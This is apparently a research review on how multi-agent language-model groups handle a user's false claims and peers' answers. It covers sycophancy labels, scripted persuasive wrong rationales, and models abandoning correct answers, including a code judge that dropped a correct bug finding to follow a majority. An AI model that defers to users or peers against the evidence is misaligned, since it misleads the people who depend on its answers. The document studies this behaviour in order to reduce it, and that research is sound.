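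By the same reasoning, Llama 3B lost less than 22 points. This decline in the group's answer is too small to call a "collapse", though an individual model may have done much worse than the group.

Every model changed its verdict in fewer than a fifth of rounds, and the smaller models did so more often than the larger ones. Kasprova and colleagues take this difference to mean that small models are more susceptible to other agents, but small models may also be less consistent when they answer the same question twice. The experiment lacks a control in which agents answer again without seeing other agents' verdicts, which would show how often they change their verdicts anyway.

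Random changes alone wouldn't lower accuracy on average, so something in the later prompts probably did. It may have been the peers' verdicts, or the invitation to reconsider with the user's claim still at the top of the prompt. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In tests of six single models, extra turns and opportunities to reconsider raised agreement by about 11 points, both in models that reason before answering and in those that don't.

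### Who moved whom

Kasprova and colleagues also tried to trace influence between models. They credit a peer with influence whenever an agent changes to the verdict that the peer gave in the previous round. For each agent, they then work out what share of this credit went to each of its five peers, so equal influence would give every peer 20%. These are the average shares, calculated from the percentages they publish:

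| Model | Average share without labels | Average share with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 26% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen 3B | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen 7B | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen 14B | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 20% |

Without labels, Llama 3B, one of the two smallest models, had the most influence. Kasprova and colleagues conclude that labels help larger and more accurate models to influence smaller ones, but their percentages only partly support this. With labels, both Llama models lost influence, but most of it went to the two smallest Qwen models. Qwen 32B, the largest model and the one that best resisted the user when tested alone, kept almost the same share, and Llama 3B still had the largest.

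It's also doubtful that the measure captures influence. There are only two verdicts, so an agent that switches to "correct" matches every peer that said "correct", and all those peers get credit. If most switches go towards the user, the models that most often side with the user will look influential even if no agent gives them special attention. The Llama models were among the most sycophantic by the end of the discussions without labels, especially in law and business ethics. With labels, most models switched towards the user less often, and that alone would move credit to models that reject the user's claim.

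When they had labels, some models also switched to the right verdict more often, and switches towards the previous round's majority became rarer. Kasprova and colleagues suggest that the labels may have helped groups reach consensus faster. Another possibility is that agents gave their peers' verdicts less weight.

### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

The researchers built the labels in three ways. The simplest uses each model's score when tested alone. Another uses its final answers in practice discussions on the questions set aside for scoring. The last starts from the solo score and adds 0.2 each time a model switches to the user's side against its own neutral answer. (It isn't clear whether this score stays fixed during the main discussions. Kasprova and colleagues describe it in one place as a fixed rating from practice and in another as a label that can change each round.)

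Agents see each peer ranked on a four-step scale from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" rather than the scores themselves, with an explanation that a more sycophantic peer has been more likely to endorse a user's incorrect stance. The researchers chose words because language models handle raw numbers less well.

All three kinds of label improved every model's accuracy. The solo scores worked best and produced the 10.5-point gain in majority accuracy. Llama 3B gained 22 points. Qwen 7B's improvement was not statistically significant in any condition.

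Kasprova and colleagues also report that sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 points for the group and by 21.6 points for Llama 3B. These drops aren't separate evidence that the labels work, because the user is always wrong. An agent's verdict is therefore accurate exactly when it disagrees with the user, and the agreement rate is 100% minus accuracy. The other two measures use the same verdicts, or the probabilities behind them, on a subset of the questions. Sycophancy could hardly have fallen in this experiment without accuracy rising, though Kasprova and colleagues take the link between the two as a sign that reducing sycophancy is worthwhile.

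The gain carried over to 15 other subjects, including anatomy, econometrics and world religions. With the same solo scores and 15 questions per subject, labels raised accuracy by 14 points. The test used the same models, kind of user and form of reply as before, so it shows that the scores work beyond the original subjects, but not that they would work in a different kind of discussion.

The researchers count 750 cases per condition, but these are 250 questions used three times, once for each measure of sycophancy. In the condition without labels, the three runs differ only by chance, so error bars calculated as if they were separate cases will be too narrow. But a gap of 10.5 points is more than two standard errors even if one counts only the 250 questions, so chance is not the main worry either.

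#### Random labels and accuracy labels

The labels indicate which peers an agent should trust, and they also serve as a warning that users can be wrong and that other agents defer to them. To see which matters, Kasprova and colleagues gave some groups labels based on random numbers, which kept the warning but made the ranking meaningless.

The real labels did better than the random ones overall, which suggests that agents used the information about specific peers. But the random labels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though generally by less, so part of the improvement seems to come from the warning alone. The text doesn't state how large that part is. On the four-step scale, the random ranking appears to have been drawn once and then kept, which weakens the control because a single random ranking of only six models could resemble the true one, or its reverse, by chance. A version with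 only two labels, "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic", avoided this problem by drawing new random labels for every question.

Other groups received a ranking based on accuracy. It also helped less consistently than the sycophancy rankings, and it reduced accuracy in some combinations of model and subject. However, according to the researchers' summary of the conditions, they presented the accuracy ranking in terms of sycophancy. Readers can therefore infer little from the result about whether sycophancy is the better guide to whom to trust, or about how agents would respond if told plainly that one peer is usually right and another is usually wrong.

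Agents would plausibly use such a statement. Batra and colleagues tested three open models and found that a peer's stated track record affected answers more than its professional status did. A sycophancy label is a kind of track record because it describes a peer's past behavior.

The 10.5-point gain is measured against the end of a discussion without labels, which had lowered accuracy. A vote over the round-0 verdicts would avoid that loss without needing labels, and it would take one verdict from each agent instead of five or six. A designer needs to know how much discussion with labels improves on that first vote. Accuracy rose over the rounds with labels, so there was some improvement, but it must be less than 10.5 points if accuracy fell without them.

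### A user who is never right

The most serious limitation is that the user is wrong on every question. An agent that always replied "incorrect" would score 100%. Anything that makes agents more likely to reject the user's claims will therefore raise accuracy, whether or not it helps them tell true claims from false ones.

A warning about sycophancy can raise accuracy when users are always wrong but lower it when they are often right. Suppose a group of agents rejects 75% of false claims and 10% of true ones without the warning, and 85% of false claims and 25% of true ones with it. On a test like that of Kasprova and colleagues, where every claim is false, the warning raises accuracy by 10 points. If 60% of users' claims are true, accuracy falls from 84% to 79%.

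Accurate labels can have the same side effect even when agents use them sensibly. An agent that gives a sycophantic peer's endorsements less weight and its rejections more will lean further towards "incorrect" than one that trusts all its peers equally. That is the right response to sycophantic peers, but agents that overdo it will reject true claims. The researchers could easily test for this by having the user endorse the right option on half the questions.

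A verdict of "incorrect" also leaves the question unanswered. The user with the coat would learn that £100 is wrong but not that the price is £96. An agent that believes the coat costs £104 is still scored as correct for saying "incorrect". This scoring makes the group's accuracy look better than it would if agents had to choose among the four options, and it hides one way a wrong user can do harm.

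*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) measured that harm in medical diagnosis. After three turns of pressure from a patient whose mistaken belief was close to the truth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, the model accepted it 2.8% of the time and changed its diagnosis 24% of the time. A test limited to whether the patient is right would miss most of these changes.

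### What a stronger claim or a newer model would change

The user in the experiment by Kasprova and colleagues is unpersuasive. The researchers pick the user's answer at random from the three wrong options, some of which will be easy to reject, and the user gives no reason for it. A sincerely mistaken user would more often choose the tempting wrong answer and could explain how they reached it.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested several ways of presenting a wrong suggestion to a single model, all worded as "in my opinion the right answer is" X "because" Y. In one version, the justification was a wrong answer that another model had given to the same exercise. Some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to it. How well a model did on the exercises was only weakly related to how much its accuracy dropped when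 the user suggested a wrong answer. So a group of stronger agents wouldn't necessarily resist a user with a plausible argument.

The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and current systems respond differently to a wrong user. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) collected 103,939 replies from eight more recent models, using 200 items, 13 kinds of pressure and four-turn conversations. The models conceded well-established facts only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Their responses depended mostly on how much work it took to check the claim and whether the model had been trained to guard against it. The user's tactics hardly mattered, and emotional or fallacious appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

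If this holds for groups, a false claim about a simple fact should rarely mislead enough current agents in round 0 to put the vote at risk. The risk would come from claims that take several steps to check. One-word replies also handicap agents most on these claims, because they leave no room to work through the steps.

*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) varied whether six copies of Qwen2.5-7B wrote their reasons before or after choosing an answer, with no wrong user involved. Final accuracy on one set of science questions was 88% either way, so answering before reasoning may be only a small handicap on easy questions. Reasoning seems to matter more when the prompt contains a wrong hint. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning makes single models less sycophantic, though it can also mask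 the sycophancy that remains.

### False claims in groups that argue

Kasprova and colleagues tested no groups that share reasons, so their results can't show whether sharing reasons would have stopped the decline. In some related experiments, agents argue about a false claim, but the claim doesn't come from a user.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some or all of the agents read a passage that contains a false fact before they debate. The debates in which all of them read it are most like those with a wrong user, whose claim also reaches every agent before the discussion starts. In debates among five agents on one set of questions, accuracy was 75% to 87%, depending on the set-up, when no agent had read the passage, and 37% to 58% when all of them had. Of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer, only 10% to 36% ended with the right one.

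Debate thus corrected some errors but left most in place, and a fully misinformed group was never as accurate as a single uninformed agent. A group misled by a user may do better, since agents can be more suspicious of a stated opinion than of a passage that looks like background information.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) studies groups in which a few participants keep repeating a false claim. The other agents could discuss the claim openly but largely failed to correct it. Agents that still privately held the right answer often didn't defend it, and agents that no longer held it rarely acknowledged the change. Larger groups and more knowledgeable models didn't prevent this. Open discussion can only help if someone argues against the claim. One-word verdicts force every agent to take a side, although an agent can still state a verdict it doesn't believe.

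*Not Just RLHF* (2026) compares a user who asserts a wrong answer with a panel of three named models that argue for the same answer. One version lengthens the user's message to match the panel's, so the amount of text can't explain a difference between the two. Other versions give the panel weak arguments or let some of its members defend the right answer. But the researchers wrote the panel into the prompt in advance, so its members can't respond to the agent or change their minds. The experiment therefore measures how a single agent reacts, not what happens to a group over several rounds.

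Reasons probably don't work equally well with and without a wrong user, because a user who persuades four of six agents also changes the reasons those agents give. Two agents might show their working for £96, while the other four repeat, in slightly different words, that a rise and a cut of 20% cancel out. Adding the effect of the user in these experiments to the effect of sharing reasons in experiments that compare the two channels without a wrong user may therefore not give the correct combined effect.

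## Matched experiments that add or remove peers' reasoning

Three studies from 2026 keep the questions the same and vary what agents see from their peers, but none includes a user who states a view. Broadly, agents that saw more from their peers changed their answers more and agreed with each other more, but the group was right about as often.

### Five copies of GPT-4o, with and without their peers' reasons

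Hao and colleagues took 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of these in round 0, and 1,040 went on to a second round. Each agent then answered every disputed question three more times, once per condition, in separate calls that all started from the same first answer.

| | Answers that changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
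|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so they are a rough measure of cost.)

On the disputed questions, individual agents scored 2.3 points higher when they saw peers' answers than when they simply answered again, and a further 1.4 points higher when they also saw peers' reasons. These gains did not improve the group's majority answers. Compared with the no-peer control, sharing reasoning corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others, while using 57% more tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so any benefit or harm is probably small. Sharing only answers scored 0.17 points lower than the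 control, or about eight questions in 4,900.

Only disputed questions got a second round. The published counts imply that the agents were unanimously right on about 3,300 questions and unanimously wrong on roughly 560. Without a second round, no kind of exchange could spoil the 3,300 right answers or correct the 560 wrong ones, which made up about half of the group's errors in round 0. The study therefore measures how sharing affects groups that already disagree. This is a sensible way to save money, but it leaves out most of the questions on which a wrong user could do damage.

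### How much agents change when nobody argues

Of the 1,923 changes that agents made without seeing any peer, 727 were corrective flips, 452 were harmful flips, and 744 went from one wrong answer to another.

When agents reconsidered, they changed 23.6% of their right answers to wrong ones and 22.2% of their wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy rose only because so many of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a group that started above about 48% accuracy would have become less accurate, so the results don't show that reconsidering makes agents more accurate in general.

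The control also reduces how much change can be attributed to peers. In the answer-only condition, 2,436 answers changed. In 55% of those cases, the agent had also changed its answer when it saw no peers, though not always to the same option. Only 960 changes (39%) met the strict test for conformity, so counting every change would have made conformity look two and a half times as common.

Part of the instability comes from the wording of the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the researchers showed agents their earlier answer and asked them either to "answer this question again" or to "reconsider" it. Agents changed 8.8% of their answers after the first, neutral instruction and 16.7% after being asked to reconsider. Perhaps the word "reconsider" suggests that the earlier answer was wrong.

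Answers can also change by chance. When Hao and colleagues put the same GPQA question to GPT-4o three times from scratch, pairs of answers disagreed 22.4% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. That is well above the 8.8%, so seeing its own earlier answer seems to make an agent's answers more consistent. The agents in Kasprova and colleagues' study did not see their earlier answers.

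Other models vary widely in how stable their answers are. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers under the no-peer control, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' choices, it changed 48%. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' answers made an unstable model change its own less. No single baseline rate of change would fit all three models, so each needs its own control.

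The finding that re-asking accounts for the gain isn't unique to GPT-4o either. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that three models did at least as well on a hard set of MMLU questions when they corrected themselves alone as when they debated.

### Reasons move agents in both directions

Any effect of peers should be clearest in the 3,277 cases where an agent kept its answer when it was alone. In 960 of them, the agent changed its answer when it saw only its peers' answers. In another 487, it kept its answer when it saw only theirs, but changed it when it could also read their reasoning.

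| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Held alone, moved by answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Held against answers, moved by reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Among these 487, reasons did slightly more harm than good, although one might expect stubborn agents to be won over mainly by good reasons. Individual accuracy across all disputed questions was still 1.4 points higher with reasons than without, so the reasoning must have helped elsewhere, for example by stopping some agents from following a wrong answer they would have followed if shown the answer alone.

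Raw counts also understate how readily wrong agents accept correction, because an agent can adopt the right answer only if a peer offers it, and 49% of the agents that were wrong on their own had no right peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right agents with wrong agents that had at least one right peer, and adjusted for how many peers already agreed with each agent. When peers shared only their answers, right agents adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time and wrong agents adopted the right one 33% of the time. When peers also shared their reasoning, the rates were 32% and 40%.

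That comparison is more informative about the two channels than the headline accuracies are. Adding peers' reasons raised both rates by seven or eight points and left the gap between them almost unchanged, so GPT-4o changed its answer more readily but was no better at choosing when to change it.

The effect was largest for agents with little support:

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right agent adopts a wrong answer: bare answers | With reasoning | Wrong agent adopts the right answer: bare answers | With reasoning |
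|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When peers explained their reasoning, an agent that alone had the right answer gave in 96% of the time. This shouldn't be read as a general rate, because there were only 98 such cases and they presumably involve questions with tempting wrong answers. But the result matters here because a group is in this position when a wrong user has persuaded every agent but one.

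The prompt may have made things worse for the agent. In every condition, the agent saw its own previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so in the reasoning condition it had to reconstruct its own argument while facing four written ones. Showing agents their own earlier reasoning might protect some of them, and would be easy to test.

### How many peers are right

In a separate test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control what peers said. They chose 250 questions that an agent had first answered wrong and answered the same way when asked again alone. They showed the agent answers from four invented peers, without any reasoning.

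| Right peers out of four | Agent ends up right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

So bare answers can correct an error that the agent wouldn't have corrected by itself, but they rarely help when one right peer faces three who chose the same wrong option. The agent seems to respond to how many peers give each answer, and a wrong user would change those numbers. Suppose three of an agent's four peers would have been right, but the user persuades two of them to give the same wrong answer as the fourth. If the rates above carried over, the agent's chance of recovering would drop from 89% to 14%, even though the peers would still be sharing only their answers.

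Agents that start out right are harder to sway than this suggests. The researchers also took agents that had answered correctly and showed them four peers, three with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. Over 14,055 cases, GPT-4o abandoned its right answer 5.1% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%. The difference from the 250 questions is probably due more to question difficulty than to the agents having started out right, because these cases include many questions on which GPT-4o's agents had not initially disagreed.

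### Results on other models and group sizes

The direction of the flips is less certain beyond the main experiment. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, strict conformity produced at least as many corrective flips as harmful ones, but the difference was often small. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 40 corrective flips and 39 harmful ones, and Qwen3-Plus had 39 and 37. Only GPT-4o's result on MMLU-Pro, with 349 corrective flips and 295 harmful ones, was clearly different from an even split.

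Newer models also produced fewer disagreements to study. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on 141 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o. If copies of a model nearly always agree in round 0, exchange of any kind can change few answers, and mistakes they share go unnoticed.

Hao and colleagues varied the group size on 60 GPQA questions. Sharing reasoning gave higher individual accuracy than sharing only answers in groups of three, seven and nine agents, but lower accuracy in groups of five and eleven. With eleven agents, accuracy was 45.9% with reasoning and 49.8% with only answers. Sixty questions are too few to establish which is better, but the reversals are another sign that the difference is small.

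### Telling agents not to follow the crowd

Peers sometimes mislead, so one might ask agents to resist them. Hao and colleagues first tried to predict which agents would give way. Confidence helped little, since GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong. The size of the opposing bloc and the number of supporters were more useful. Their model used nine such features from round 0. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, it ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. For harmful flips, the figure was 66%.

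They then gave the fifth of agents at highest risk an extra instruction to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong and another was better. Harmful flips towards peers fell by 1.4 points in this group, corrective flips by 2.1 and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

In an earlier trial, the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started out right. Among the fifth of these at highest risk, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. An instruction to stand firm helps agents known to be right, but a real system doesn't know which agents those are. Without that knowledge, the instruction suppressed good and bad influence alike.

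### Seven judges of code

Hao and colleagues studied copies of one model, whereas Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, used a panel of seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running the programs against a full set of tests.

The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw its six peers' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order. Among the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the panel was unanimous on 39.5% in the first vote, 95.2% after one later round, and 99.3% after all three. The majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs.

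If every dissenter joins the existing majority, the judges become unanimous without changing any majority verdict. That is nearly what happened, since 96% of the judges who changed their minds moved towards the majority they had seen. The figures imply that the judges split on 176 of the 291 programs in round 0 and that the majority was right on 160 of those, so a dissenter who joined the majority was usually correcting an error.

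#### Where the agreement came from

Shu reran the first exchange under other conditions, starting each time from the same first verdicts. These comparisons cover 280 programs, on which 43.2% of first votes were unanimous:

| What judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
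| Real verdicts only | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Surprisingly, the seven different models in the first row came to agree on nearly all the programs, though each was asked to take a second careful look and told nothing about the others. They may each have caught mistakes in their first verdicts, or the request for a second look may have shifted their verdicts in the same direction. In either case, most of the agreement that follows a debate could have arisen without one.

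Adding the peers' reasoning to their verdicts raised unanimity by 4.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). This increase isn't evidence that the reasons made the panel more accurate. It also isn't purely an effect of argument, because the reasons made the prompt longer. The judges saw only short excerpts, so fuller arguments might have a larger effect.

The percentages in the last column compare totals, so they don't mean that 80% of the individual changes in a debate would have happened anyway. Judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of verdicts in all four conditions, and peers mainly affected the direction of those changes. When Shu showed judges random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority, and the panel ended up less united than if it had seen nothing. In one real debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped the finding because "the majority of reviewers correctly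 identified this as a correct implementation".

Some judges changed their verdicts far more often than others. On the same programs, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real peers, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the seven judges by how often they changed their verdicts gave almost the same order with random peers, so the rate seems to depend more on the judge than on the content of its peers' responses.

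#### The responses that dropped out

Shu's main comparison uses 291 of the 600 programs. If a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, the study dropped that program from the current round and all later ones. It dropped 277 programs in the first exchange.

The missing programs were harder than the rest. In round 0, the panel had split four to three on 31% of them, compared with under 4% of the programs that remained, and it had been right on 71% of the missing programs and 92% of the others. Comparing all 600 programs before the exchange with only the remaining ones after it would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points, so Shu follows a fixed set of programs throughout.

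Using a fixed set makes the comparison fair but still leaves out the lost cases. The finding that accuracy barely moved applies to programs on which the panel was already right more than 90% of the time, and how debate affects the contested programs remains unknown. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the first 277 losses. Shu repeated the analysis without that judge and found a similar jump, from 55.4% to 95.3%, but that check covered 298 programs, hardly more than before.

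#### Dissent as a warning

Unanimity makes errors harder for users to notice even when accuracy stays the same, because a split vote can be a sign that an answer needs checking. In round 0, the panel was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those 24. By round 3, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round of exchange raised the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

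Shu describes this as debate erasing the signal that had flagged two-thirds of the panel's errors. That signal, a split vote, was weaker than this suggests, because 60% of all the votes were split. The panel was wrong on 9% of the split votes in this set and 7% of the unanimous ones. A close vote was a much better warning. Across the full 600 programs, the panel was right on 65% of its four-to-three votes and 86% of the others. Only ten of the 291 programs had a four-to-three vote before debate, two had one after the first round, and none did after that.

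Close votes also give an outside check a chance to change the verdict. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result, trying each judge in turn. Before the exchange, this corrected the panel's verdict on two programs. After the exchange, it never changed a verdict, because one vote can reverse a panel of seven only when the panel is split four to three.

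Shu advises running such checks before the judges vote a second time, with or without peers. A system that saves its round-0 votes can still use them as a warning after the debate.

### Rationales that no longer match their answers

If agents benefit from following a peer's argument, they should do worse when peers' answers come with the wrong arguments. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* tests this by adding a third condition to its comparison of writing reasons before and after answering. Its six copies of Qwen2.5-7B met in pairs for 20 rounds, shared answers with short rationales, and could see their last three meetings. In the third condition, the agents still wrote the rationale first, but the researchers shuffled the rationales so that they no longer matched the answers shown with them.

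The questions were 295 science items from a benchmark called ARC-Challenge and 100 MMLU items on which Qwen2.5-7B was especially unsure.

| | ARC: accuracy | ARC: all agree | ARC: wrong consensus | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: all agree | MMLU: wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then rationale | 87.7% | 90.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 49.0% | 28.3% |
| Rationale, then answer | 88.0% | 89.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
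| Rationale first, shuffled | 88.7% | 87.4% | 5.3% | 42.4% | 52.8% | 27.0% |

On ARC, mismatched rationales did about as well as matching ones. On the harder MMLU questions, individual accuracy was again almost the same, and the majority was right slightly more often with shuffled rationales (43.5%) than with matching ones (42.5%). Shuffling did reduce agreement, by eight points on MMLU, and groups reached fewer consensuses, both right and wrong. Matching rationales seem to have helped agents agree on an answer but not to have made that answer more likely to be right.

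Writing a rationale before answering may have helped agents more than reading their peers' rationales. MMLU accuracy was about six points higher than when agents wrote their rationale after answering, and it stayed high when the rationales they read were the wrong ones. But the order also changes the rationales that peers read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing first. With 100 questions and a single random seed, some of the gap could be due to chance.

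The shuffled condition is also a weaker test than it appears. If a swapped rationale came from another agent working on the same question, it would often support the displayed answer anyway, particularly on ARC, where most agents agreed. The swap might even give an agent a good argument that it needed. The result is evidence that agents don't carefully match each argument to its conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the content of arguments doesn't matter.

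### Why bare answers did so little harm

Kasprova and colleagues saw accuracy fall when agents exchanged one-word verdicts on a false claim. In the studies without such a claim, exchanging bare answers did the group little or no harm. One obvious reason is that no one had pushed the agents towards the same mistake. Shu's judges could follow the majority safely because it was nearly always right. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the majority was right on only about 42% of the disputed questions, but its errors had no common outside source, so exchanging answers could help as much as it could hurt. A persuasive false claim would make harm more likely.

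Hao and colleagues' agents also reasoned before every choice, even when they saw only bare answers. This may have protected them considerably. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), letting agents reason before answering cut their conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. So the near-tie between the two channels in the GPT-4o experiment means that peers' reasoning added little for agents that were already reasoning, but bare answers may not be enough for agents that aren't.

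Still, lack of room to reason can't be the whole explanation for the fall that Kasprova and colleagues observed. Shu's judges had to give their verdict on the first line, before any explanation, and their majority verdict got no worse. In the graph-feedback study, some groups exchanged only answer letters for 20 rounds and wrote no reasoning. Their individual accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.6 points from the first round to the last, depending on the questions and on how the study paired the agents. On the MMLU items, about 15% of answers went from wrong to right and about 15% from right to wrong.

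This makes the user's false claim a more likely cause than the one-word format alone, though the models, questions and prompts differ too much between the studies to be sure. The two could also compound each other. An agent that can't write out its reasoning may do well enough while its peers are mostly right, but have no reasoning of its own to rely on once the user has persuaded them.

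## Experiments on persuasive errors and on agents' own reasoning

In the matched experiments, reading peers' reasoning made agents more likely to adopt wrong answers as well as right ones. They can't show what makes an argument for a wrong answer persuasive, because each explanation came with a particular answer and number of supporters. Hao and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with one scripted peer. For each question, the peer always gave the same wrong answer, and only the text around that answer changed.

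### One wrong answer, presented four ways

The prompt stated that the model's previous answer was correct, included the peer's wrong answer, and requested a new answer. In one condition the peer only stated the wrong answer, and in another it asserted that the answer was correct. In the other two, the peer added either generic text that would fit any question or a plausible rationale specific to the question.

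The generic text sounds like an explanation but has no content. In one sample, the peer's answer is said to be correct because "it provides the kind of conclusion required by the question". The specific rationales, written by GPT-5.4, discuss the subject matter. One concerns GARCH, a standard model of how the volatility of financial returns changes over time. The peer correctly claims that the model captures the way turbulent periods cluster together, but wrongly claims that it also captures how falls in price raise volatility more than equal rises do.

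The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

| What the peer provides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Insisting that the answer was correct did not change how often GPT-4o adopted it. Generic text raised adoption by 13 points over that assertion, and a specific rationale raised it by another 9. Generic text halved adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and hardly affected it in Qwen3-Plus. A specific rationale persuaded all three models most often, raising adoption 17 to 31 points above the bare answer.

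The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so some of their effect on GPT-4o could come from length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the generic text's extra 130 tokens made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to follow the peer.

The rates are far higher than one should expect in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues drew their 500 cases from 100 questions on which peers' reasoning seemed to have talked GPT-4o out of a right answer. The "previous answer" in the prompt was also often fictional, since GPT-4o had really given the right answer in only 253 cases. In another 193 (39%), it had already chosen the same wrong answer as the scripted peer by itself. This probably helps explain why one anonymous peer with a bare answer could move it so often. The cases also reflected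 GPT-4o's particular weaknesses, so the lower rates for the other models don't show that they are harder to persuade in general.

In another version, with different texts and new calls to GPT-4o, generic text added only 2 points to the effect of a bare answer, while a specific rationale added a further 12. The effect of generic text seems to depend on its wording and on the model reading it, but a specific rationale had an effect in every version.

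Hao and colleagues also selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had answered correctly on its own and again after seeing a bare wrong answer. Generic text then persuaded it in 30% of them and a specific rationale in 54%. When they retested the same cases with new calls and somewhat different prompts, the bare answer persuaded it in 45.5% and the specific rationale in 72.4%. Much of the earlier resistance must have been luck or an effect of the wording, so the first results overstate how often argument succeeds where a bare answer fails. The main experiment had 487 cases in which agents resisted answers but gave way to reasoning, and some of those agents might likewise have given way to the answers on another try.

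### Agents that already hold the evidence

In these experiments, an agent has only its own knowledge with which to judge a peer's argument. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it also has the material needed to answer, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database. One agent drafts an answer with its reasoning. A second agent receives the question, the draft and this material, and gives the final answer. For comparison, the second agent also answers from the same prompt with "N/A" in place of the draft.

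GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts in the main experiment, so the errors were natural. Five models acted as the second agent on five sets of tasks, which included writing database queries and combining facts from several passages. Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable if the second agent answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without a draft. Across the 25 combinations of model and task, seeing the draft led the second agent to answer 297 of 2,667 solvable questions (11.1%) incorrectly. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

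Those percentages understate the danger of a wrong draft, because they include questions on which the draft was right. GPT-4o-mini produced 92 wrong drafts of database queries. As the second agent, it answered 17 of those questions correctly without the draft. With the draft, it answered only 6 of those 17 correctly and none of the others. The sample is small, but losing 11 of 17 correct answers (65%) is much worse than losing 32%.

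In 77 of 82 lost answers that Gong and colleagues examined, the second agent gave the same wrong answer as the draft, so it was rarely just confused.

When GPT-4o-mini reviewed wrong drafts instead of blank ones under the same instructions, it lost 34 right answers and gained 5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, so reconsidering alone doesn't explain the losses. Answering before seeing the draft, as agents do in round 0 of a debate, didn't protect the model.

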